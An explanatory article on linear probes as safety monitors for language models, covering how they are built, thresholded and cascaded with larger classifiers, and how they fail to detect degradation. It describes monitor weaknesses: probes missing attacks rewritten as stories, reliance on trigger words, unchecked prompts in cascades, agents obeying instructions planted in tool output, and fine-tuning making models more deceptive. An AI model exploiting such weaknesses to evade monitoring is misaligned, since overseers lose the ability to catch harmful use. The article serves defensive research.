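# Linear probes and a language model's own degradation: what internal readings of safety show

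## What a linear probe is, and what detecting one's own degradation could mean

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network, usually to test whether some property of the input, such as its grammar, truth or harmfulness, can be detected there. Fitting the probe does not change the network. Probes began as a research tool around 2015. AI companies now run them alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to catch dangerous requests with little extra computation.

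Further training after release, compression and long conversations can each make a language model less capable or less safe. A probe might detect the decline before it shows in the model's answers. In principle, the model could also receive the probe's reading and act on it.

### Layers, tokens and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which revises the numbers. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. The list of numbers at a given layer and token is called an activation. The model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what each layer does. They stay fixed until somebody changes them, while activations differ with every text.

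Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe the parts of a transformer as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which mainly moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their output to what arrived. If *h*ₗ stands for the activation after layer *l*, and one leaves aside a rescaling step, then

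*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(*h*′ₗ), where *h*′ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁).

The residual stream is therefore a running sum of the token's initial list of numbers and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers usually probe it because a single reading halfway through the model includes the contributions of all the earlier layers.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant offset:

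*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_d*h*_d + *b*.

The result *s* is the probe's score. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. Researchers average its activations over many texts about cats and get, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is a direction in the space of possible activations. If those three numbers are the probe's weights, an activation of (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.825 and one of (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. Adding an offset of −0.4 makes the first score positive, which means "cat", and the second negative. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and a fitting procedure usually finds the weights from labelled examples, but the score is calculated the same way.

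Whether a probe this simple can work depends on how the model represents information. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that how far an activation extends in that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list concepts with more complex structure, which a linear probe can miss entirely.

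### From thermometer to safety monitor

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the method to image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network at once. Each probe has its own adjustable parameters, but it does not affect the network it measures.

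A linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum of a layer's activations can separate the cases. This differs from how much information the layer holds about the input, which can only stay level or shrink from one layer to the next. In the notation of information theory, if *X* determines *Y* and *Y* determines *Z*, then I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*), where I is the information that two quantities share. A late layer therefore cannot hold more information than an early one about whether a photograph shows a lion, but it can hold that information in a form that is easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody could read it quickly enough to react to the lion. This matters when looking for degradation, because a probe's accuracy can fall while the information is still in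 the network in a less convenient form.

Alain and Bengio had already considered using probes to find faults in a network. A network's overall error can improve during training while a stretch of its layers carries no useful signal, and a probe in that stretch exposes the fault. Detecting degradation is similar, except that they were looking for a failure to learn, and degradation is the loss of something the model once had.

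The attraction is somewhat different in AI safety, where a model's answers may be unreliable or manipulated by a user. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) states the common premise of the safety work, that the activations may hold relevant structure that is easier to read than to draw out through the model's behaviour. Probes are also cheap. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the running cost, whereas monitoring with a second language model can double it. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they report that the work informed probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which extends Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a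 model out of its restrictions), uses a linear probe as the first of two stages. OpenAI also puts activation probes first among the layers of its monitoring, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Most of these monitors judge individual requests or actions. A probe can be good at detecting whether a prompt is an attempt at hacking without showing whether the model has become worse since last month. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that studies usually evaluate a monitor on the same model it was developed for. Such studies treat the model as fixed, but studying degradation requires letting the model change.

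### What can get worse

Degradation here means that a model has become less competent or less safe in its behaviour than it was in a specified earlier state. A probe that detects one form of degradation may miss another.

The simplest kind of degradation is lost competence, where some change makes a model worse at something it could do before, such as long division, writing Norwegian or recalling a drug's side effects. The usual cause is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, which adjusts weights that older skills also depend on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner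 width of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Such changes have become routine because they take so little computation, but they can still do harm, since a small addition in the right place can alter the model's behaviour a good deal.

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as how to make a poison, but later fine-tuning can undo some of that training. The model may still do as well as before on math and programming tests, so its developers will not notice the loss unless they look for it.

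Fine-tuning can also shift a model's disposition, its general tendencies across situations. The model may flatter more, deceive more readily, or carry a bad habit learned on a narrow task into unrelated ones. Researchers call a broad shift of this last kind emergent misalignment. It is harder to identify than a lost refusal because no single kind of request brings it out.

Quantization damages a model without any training. It stores the weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16, and quantization rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Random noise in the weights or activations has a comparable effect, and researchers sometimes add it deliberately so that they can measure damage of a known size.

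The changes described so far last until someone reverses them, but a decline can also be temporary and leave the weights unchanged. Over a long conversation or task, the accumulated text changes the activations, and the model may lose track of what it was doing or become less cautious, then behave normally in the next conversation. One example is drift along what researchers call the "Assistant Axis". According to the summary in the newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, this drift occurs in emotionally charged conversations and accompanies more harmful responses.

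None of these is visible in a single reading. A score of 0.3 on a probe for refusal is no more a sign of decline than a weight of seventy kilograms is a sign of illness; one has to know the earlier figure. For a fine-tuned model the natural comparison is the model before fine-tuning, and for a quantized one it is the full-precision original. For a decline within a conversation it is the start of that conversation, or the same question in a fresh one. With the same *n* test inputs in both states, the simplest measure is the average change in score:

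Δ = (1/*n*) Σ [*s*_now(*x*ᵢ) − *s*_before(*x*ᵢ)].

This assumes that a given score means the same thing in both states, which may not hold after an update. It also doesn't show whether the change is for the worse. A model that refuses less may have become less cautious, or it may have stopped refusing harmless questions that merely sound alarming. Someone has to decide beforehand which changes count as losses. They also have to choose which properties to test, since, as Belinkov observes, a probe can only test for a property picked in advance. For example, a probe for refusal won't detect that the model has lost its ability to use Norwegian.

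### Three ways a model could "detect" its own decline

The phrase "the model detects its own degradation" covers at least three arrangements, which differ in what the model itself has to do.

In outside monitoring, engineers run a probe on the model's activations, compare the scores with earlier ones and raise an alarm if they have changed. The model itself does nothing, so the detection is its "own" only in the sense that the signal comes from its activations and not from its answers.

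Feedback means using the probe's reading to influence the model, by including it in the prompt, in a tool the model can call, or in the training signal. A model that receives a reading indicating degradation might answer more cautiously or hand the task to a person.

The remaining arrangement is unaided self-report, with no probe. A user asks the model whether it has changed, and its reply is the only evidence. Interest in this arrangement rests on what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, the idea that a model can, with suitable prompting, draw on internal variables that an observer of its behaviour could not reliably recover. They advise caution. Language models learn to produce fluent explanations, which may not match the model's actual computation.

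Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, and the comparison helps separate three cases. A nurse can take a patient's temperature, the patient can read the thermometer and go to bed, or the patient can say without a thermometer that he feels feverish. Success in one case is only weak evidence of success in the others.

Even if a probe lets an outside monitor detect degradation perfectly, the later layers that produce the model's words may not use the pattern the probe found, in which case questioning the model will not reveal it. The model also might not respond sensibly if it were given the probe's reading. It might ignore the number, or become cautious at any mention of a safety score, whatever the score is. To distinguish that caution from real use of the reading, an experimenter would have to supply false readings as well as true ones.

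Accurate self-reports also don't show that a model has access to its own activations or that a linear probe would work on it. The model may correctly report that something is wrong because it has seen its own mistakes earlier in the conversation, or because the question hinted at the answer. A probe may fail on the same model if the relevant information has a form that no weighted sum can pick up.

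Feedback and self-report share a further difficulty that outside monitoring avoids. The model that has to interpret the warning may itself have deteriorated, so it could misjudge the reading too. Feedback through training raises another problem because the probe then changes the model it measures. Alain and Bengio touched on this in a closing remark, where they imagined training a network to make some of its layers less useful to linear classifiers and noted that the probes would then no longer be non-invasive.

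### From a score to a prediction

Even for outside monitoring alone, the way from an accurate probe to a statement about a model's safety runs through three inferences.

The first inference is that because the probe separates harmful from harmless requests, the activations contain information about harmfulness. Probes are best suited to support this inference, but it can go wrong. The probe may have memorised its examples or learned to detect something that merely accompanies harmfulness, such as certain words. The reverse inference, that a model does not encode a property because a probe's accuracy is low, is weaker, and Barez and colleagues count it among the improper uses of probing.

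Finding information in a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe on the activations of an already trained model, and the model's own task plays no part in training the probe. The probe can therefore find information that is left over from earlier processing and has no influence on the answer. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing it and seeing whether the output changes.

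The last inference is from a model's use of a representation to its behaviour. A representation of harmfulness may influence whether a model refuses, yet the model may still comply because other influences on the answer outweigh it in a given conversation. Barez and colleagues accept probing for early detection and for deciding what to examine more closely, but they list evaluating a model's safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses.

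Which of these inferences are needed depends on how the probe is used. A filter that blocks requests for malware needs only the first, because its score just has to rise when a request is malicious. It doesn't matter whether the model itself uses the same information. Someone who uses a probe to claim that fine-tuning has made a model less safe needs all three inferences to hold, both before and after the fine-tuning.

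## Building a probe and setting its threshold

The steps for building a probe are much the same for any property. Researchers collect labelled examples, choose a layer and token position, record the activations there and fit the probe's weights. They then test the probe on new examples and decide how high a score must be to count as an alarm.

### Examples and layers

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. In its first attempts, particular words gave the stakes away, so the team had it first invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then write messages that people in those situations might send, in varied tones, lengths and languages.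 GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the team dropped those rated 4 to 7. The finished training set had about 8,000 messages.

Dropping the ambiguous cases makes the labels more reliable. However, the team filtered its test data the same way, so the test was probably easier than real traffic, which includes ambiguous cases. The labels also depend on how GPT-4o rates stakes, although the team's own annotations mostly agreed with its ratings.

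The amount of data varies between studies. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 examples.

Researchers usually find the best layer by trial. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes for errors, fits a separate probe at every layer and keeps the most accurate. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on four fifths of the training data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth has served as the test. In Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then declined slowly, and they used layer 31. Kramár and colleagues took a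 layer halfway through the model. They recommend saving the activations to disk so that many probes can be tried without running the language model again.

### Fitting the weights

Write **w**·**x** for the weighted sum of an activation **x** with weights **w**. The probe's score is then

*s* = **w**·**x** + *b*.

Most probes get **w** and *b* from logistic regression, which converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

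*p* = σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)).

A score of 0 gives *p* = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. If the label *y* is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, the fitting procedure looks for the **w** and *b* that minimise the cross-entropy loss

*L* = −Σ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)].

This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A harmful prompt with *p* = 0.4 adds 0.92 to the loss, and one with *p* = 0.01 adds 4.6. The probe must be well calibrated for *p* to be read as the probability that a prompt is harmful. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated the stakes, and the size of the error differed between datasets.

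A simpler method needs no optimisation. One averages the activations of the positive examples to get **μ**₊ and those of the negative examples to get **μ**₋, and then takes the difference:

**w** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses this difference-of-means direction alongside logistic regression to separate rhetorical questions from genuine ones. To get a yes-or-no answer, one can put the boundary halfway between the two averages, which makes the offset *b* = −**w**·(**μ**₊ + **μ**₋)/2. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) does this when probing for the truth of medical statements.

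### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates, and that harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference of means is **w** = (2, 0). The midpoint is (2, 1), which gives *b* = −4 and

*s* = 2*x*₁ − 4.

The score is zero where *x*₁ = 2, so the boundary is a vertical line at that value. A new prompt with activation (2.6, 1) scores 1.2, so the probe classifies it as harmful.

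A prompt at (2.6, 9) also scores 1.2, because the weight on the second coordinate is zero. Moving an activation in any direction **v** perpendicular to **w** leaves its score unchanged, since **w**·(**x** + **v**) = **w**·**x** whenever **w**·**v** = 0. This seriously limits a probe's ability to detect degradation. If the second coordinate governed how firmly the model refused, fine-tuning could move the harmful prompts from (3, 1) to (3, −4) without changing their scores. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 coordinates, so a linear probe that measures movement along one direction misses movement along 8,191 independent directions perpendicular to it.

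The example also shows when logistic regression does better. Suppose the prompts in each group instead spread out along a diagonal, so that harmful prompts lie at (3 + *t*, 1 + *t*) and harmless ones at (1 + *t*, 1 + *t*), with *t* anywhere from −2 to 2. The averages and the difference-of-means direction are the same as before. But harmful prompts now have *x*₁ between 1 and 5 and harmless ones between −1 and 3, so the vertical boundary misclassifies many of them. The weights (1, −1) separate the groups perfectly, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 2 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one. Logistic regression can find such a direction because it fits all the examples, not just the two averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also points out this advantage.

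This flexibility makes overfitting easy, because with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, some combination of weights will nearly always separate the training set, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty for large weights, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* also rescales each coordinate to a common mean and spread before fitting. Difference of means has nothing to tune, so it is harder to overfit. If it works about as well as logistic regression, the two groups are separate in the activations, and the result depends little on the fitting procedure.

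### From many tokens to one score

A prompt has an activation for every token, and the probe has to reduce them to a single score. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways to do this, and Cunningham and colleagues added a moving average. In the table, *s*ₜ is the score at token *t* and *T* is the number of tokens.

| Method | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/*T*) Σ *s*ₜ |
| Last token | *s*_T |
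| Maximum | the largest *s*ₜ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of *s*ₜ over any run of, say, 40 tokens |
| Softmax | Σ *a*ₜ*s*ₜ, with *a*ₜ proportional to exp(*s*ₜ/φ) for a constant φ |
| Attention | Σ *a*ₜ(**v**·**x**ₜ), with *a*ₜ proportional to exp(**q**·**x**ₜ) |
| Exponential moving average | the largest *e*ₜ, where *e*ₜ = ½σ(*s*ₜ) + ½*e*ₜ₋₁ and *e*₀ = 0 |

In the softmax and attention probes, the weights *a*ₜ add up to 1. The attention probe learns a direction **q** that determines how much each token counts and a direction **v** that determines whether that token raises or lowers the score.

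The mean, softmax and attention probes did best on McKenzie and colleagues' data, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. The researchers suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, which favours methods that use every token.

Averaging scores over the whole prompt fails when the dangerous part is short. In a 10,000-token prompt where 20 dangerous tokens score 5 and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless text. The moving average reaches 0.97 within five tokens of the dangerous passage, compared with about 0.27 elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the moving average for this reason. In their tests, the plain mean did worse than even the smallest language model they had trained as a classifier.

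To measure the problem, Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks among large amounts of code, in prompts of up to a million tokens. At the thresholds they chose, the mean probe missed 99% of these requests. The moving average missed under 2%, but it also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Taking a maximum over a long text makes false alarms more likely, because a single suspicious passage is enough to trigger one.

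Their preferred design first passes each activation through a small neural network, so it is no longer a linear probe. It then computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of the long-context attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Going from the mean probe to the best design lowered the error by 3.9 percentage points, whereas picking the best of 100 random starting points typically lowered it by only 0.3.

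### Ranking and catching

Researchers test a finished probe on held-out examples, which played no part in the fitting, but overlap between the test and training sets is easy to miss. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that 207 of the 969 requests in a published test set for predicting refusals also appeared in the training set. The probe did about as well on the other 762, so the overlap did no harm in that case.

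The usual summary of a test is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(*S*₊ > *S*₋) + ½ Pr(*S*₊ = *S*₋).

If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

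AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but a monitor in use needs one. The threshold determines both recall (the true-positive rate), which is the share of harmful cases the probe flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so comparing probes fairly means measuring their recall at the same false-positive rate.

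Probes with a high AUROC often miss many cases when the threshold is set to allow few false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 over six test sets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Gao found a more extreme case with AgentDojo, a test of whether an AI agent carries out instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. A probe with an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The sample is small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate is too large for sample size to explain.

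AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. A probe can rank most pairs correctly and still give a few harmless cases such high scores that any threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most harmful cases. Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-positive rates, which lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised recall from 78% to 81% at the threshold set for 10% false alarms. This was an exploratory result on test data he had already inspected, and a version aimed at 5% false alarms failed. Instead of using the full AUROC, Cunningham and colleagues plot false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale and measure the area under that part of the curve.

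### Choosing the threshold

The midpoint between two averages is a sensible boundary only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data separate from the test data. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Their preferred probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the mean probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor.

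The preferred probe missed 42% of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Flash missed. The total error barely reflects this because it gives missed attacks little weight. The paper's text also describes one probe variant as better than all the language models, but its main table lists that variant's error as 2.50%, higher than the errors of both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

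Alternatively, one can fix the maximum false-positive rate and choose the lowest threshold that meets it. This requires enough harmless examples. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among *m* harmless examples. If more than 5% of all harmless cases score above it, then all *m* examples came from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most 0.95^*m*. For this probability to be below 5%, *m* must be at least 59. The same calculation requires 299 examples for a false-positive rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

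With few harmless examples, operators have to set thresholds cautiously, which lowers recall. Gao combined a probe with a text classifier and obtained an AUROC of 0.957 on McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark, but he had only 69 harmless examples for setting thresholds. The thresholds he set for false-positive rates of 5% and 10% were so strict that the actual rates were 0.7% and 2.3%, and recall was only 64% and 74%.

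A threshold can also produce more false alarms than intended. In the AgentDojo test, a threshold that should have kept the false alarm rate below 10% produced a rate of 18.7%, because the test cases differed from those Gao had used to set it. An update to the model can have the same effect. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely over the course of a task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of setting off at least one.

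### When harmful cases are rare

Even a good probe produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and one input in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million inputs, 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Of the 10,094 alarms, only 95, or 0.94%, are true.

In general, if π is the base rate (the share of inputs that are harmful), *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

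π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

If half the inputs were harmful, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets this way, so a probe's precision on them is almost no guide to its precision in use. AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the share of harmful inputs. For half of the alarms to be correct at a base rate of one in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of the original figure.

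### Passing cases to a larger model

A probe whose alarms are 99% false can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a closer look. In the example, the probe reduces a million inputs to about 10,000, which a slower, more accurate monitor can then examine. If that monitor also had 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and made its mistakes independently of the probe, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, since a prompt that misleads one classifier often misleads another.

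The arrangement makes sense because probes need so little computation. By McKenzie and colleagues' estimates, which exclude computing the activations, their attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an eight-billion-parameter language model needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. The probe did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B itself to judge the stakes worked better; McKenzie and colleagues report its AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. Training the probe further on as few as 32 labelled examples of the kind of data it would be used on improved it considerably, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted model.

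The teams differ on which cases to send to the larger model. McKenzie and colleagues sent those closest to the probe's median score, then averaged the larger model's score with the probe's. They don't recommend selecting cases this way in actual use, because the median marks the uncertain cases in a balanced test set, but the median request in ordinary traffic is plainly harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues passed inputs that scored above a low threshold to the larger classifier and treated the rest as harmless. If the probe costs *C*₁ to run, the larger classifier costs *C*₂ and a fraction *f* of harmless inputs is passed on, the average cost is *C*₁ + *f C*₂. With a probe at 0.1% of the larger classifier's cost and 5% of inputs passed on, the average is 5.1% of the larger classifier's cost. The team reports cutting costs by more than a factor of ten with no significant loss of accuracy,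 although its cost figures are illustrative because the true ones are confidential. Some combinations were slightly more accurate than the larger classifier alone, because the probe screened out inputs that the classifier would have wrongly flagged. Anthropic's later system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses a probe in the second stage too, alongside a separate classifier.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their probe decides the cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and its error was lowest when Flash handled about 8% of the prompts. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea within a single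 monitor, which starts with a linear probe and adds terms that multiply coordinates together only if the probe's result is ambiguous.

In a cascade, the stronger model never checks an attacker's prompt that gets past the probe, and average accuracy hides this weakness. Cunningham and colleagues tested with prompts from human attackers who had been trying to defeat other classifiers and did not know about the probes. Attackers who could practise against the probes might do much better.

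## Checking that the probe reads more than the wording of the text

A probe can do well on held-out examples without detecting the property its builders had in mind. If every harmful prompt in the data begins with "how to" and every harmless one asks for a poem, a probe that detects "how to" gets a perfect score. Held-out examples from the same collection share the flaw, so testing on them doesn't reveal it.

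The usual way to check for degradation is to give the same prompts to the earlier and later versions of a model and compare the probe's scores. A probe that detects only the wording of the prompts may give similar scores however far the model has deteriorated. If the probe runs on the model's answers instead, fine-tuning that changes only their style can change the score and be mistaken for deterioration.

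### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also succeed because it has learned to do the task itself, relying little on what the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, an early language model, and the task of labelling each word with its part of speech. A probe could recognise each word and memorise its usual tag, such as "noun" for "dog", even if the activations held no grammatical information.

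To measure how well a probe can memorise, they invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Grammatical information is no help with such labels. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The 71.2% means that even the linear probe memorised a great deal. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It memorises so well that its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

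Selectivity can also reverse a comparison based on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps the probe even if that layer doesn't represent grammar any better. Similarly, when a probe loses accuracy after fine-tuning, the model may have lost the property, or the words may only have become harder to identify.

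Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Harmfulness is usually a property of a whole prompt. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels are unlike language, since a control task gives "love" a single tag even though it can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity was misleading in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where one probing method looked the least selective because it scored 74% on a control task, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. Activations contain the identity of each word, so success on a control task needn't come from the probe alone.

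### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort behind a probe's accuracy as well as the accuracy. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. If a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at *p* = 0.9. The sender must also transmit the probe, so the total is

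*L* = *L*(probe) − Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | **x**ᵢ).

A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits to describe. On ELMo's word embeddings, a neural-network probe scored higher on the control task than on the real one (96.3% against 93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the total description length was still greater for the control task, at 267 kilobits against 163 for the real one.

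An easier version of the method doesn't require describing the probe. Researchers train the probe on a small part of the data, use it to encode the next part, add that part to the training data and repeat. The total code length is short if the probe can learn the property from a few examples. The method doesn't depend on single words, so it also works for whole prompts.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above its word embeddings. A probe on the random version's first layer labelled parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained model, so training the layers above the embeddings added only about two points.

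Selectivity and description length do not show whether a probe relies on the wording of the prompts. If a few words are enough to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, a probe can learn that simple rule from few examples, and the description length is short.

### False Sense of Security

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for malicious prompts detect harmfulness or something more superficial. They used Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and took the last layer's activation at the last token. Their main probe was a support vector machine, another classifier that separates two groups with a boundary. They trained it on pairs of public datasets, one malicious and one harmless, such as malicious questions from BeaverTailsEval and everyday instructions from Alpaca.

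The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The team then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences and have no access to the language model. These scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Word counts could therefore explain most of the probes' success, though the probes could also have reached similar accuracy in a different way.

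The probes did much worse on new datasets. They detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not in their training data, and correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless instructions in Dolly. They labelled most prompts harmless, including the harmful ones. Larger models didn't help. With one training set, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama detected 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts, compared with 7.5% for the probe on the 8-billion-parameter version.

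Each of these test sets contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so the figures depend heavily on the threshold. Some of the failure could come from a badly placed threshold rather than a bad ranking, but moving the threshold would not fix all of it. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10% of the Dolly instructions. A tenth of the harmless prompts therefore scored higher than every harmful one, which limits the AUROC between the two sets to at most about 0.90. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the actual AUROC.

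The team also had GPT-4o remove the harm from malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, the false alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%. Single words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

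Changing the layer, model or classifier made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed on new data, and so did probes on models without instruction tuning. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the cleaned prompts as the support vector machine. A probe on the first layer reached 94% to 98% on familiar datasets, although the model has done hardly any processing by then.

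Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes mainly learn trigger words and what they call instructional patterns, the typical phrasing of a malicious request. They consider this a limitation inherent to probing, not a fault in the models. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models classified at least 96% of the prompts correctly in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench.

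The experiments are strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing. They don't fully support the claim about probing in general, because the malicious and harmless training prompts came from collections with different styles. Either style or harmfulness could separate the examples, and nothing in the fitting procedure favored harmfulness. The team's instructions to GPT-4o also suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes", so some cleaned prompts were odd, which may have affected the scores. The direct questions to the models covered only the original datasets, so they don't show that the models would have handled the cleaned prompts better.

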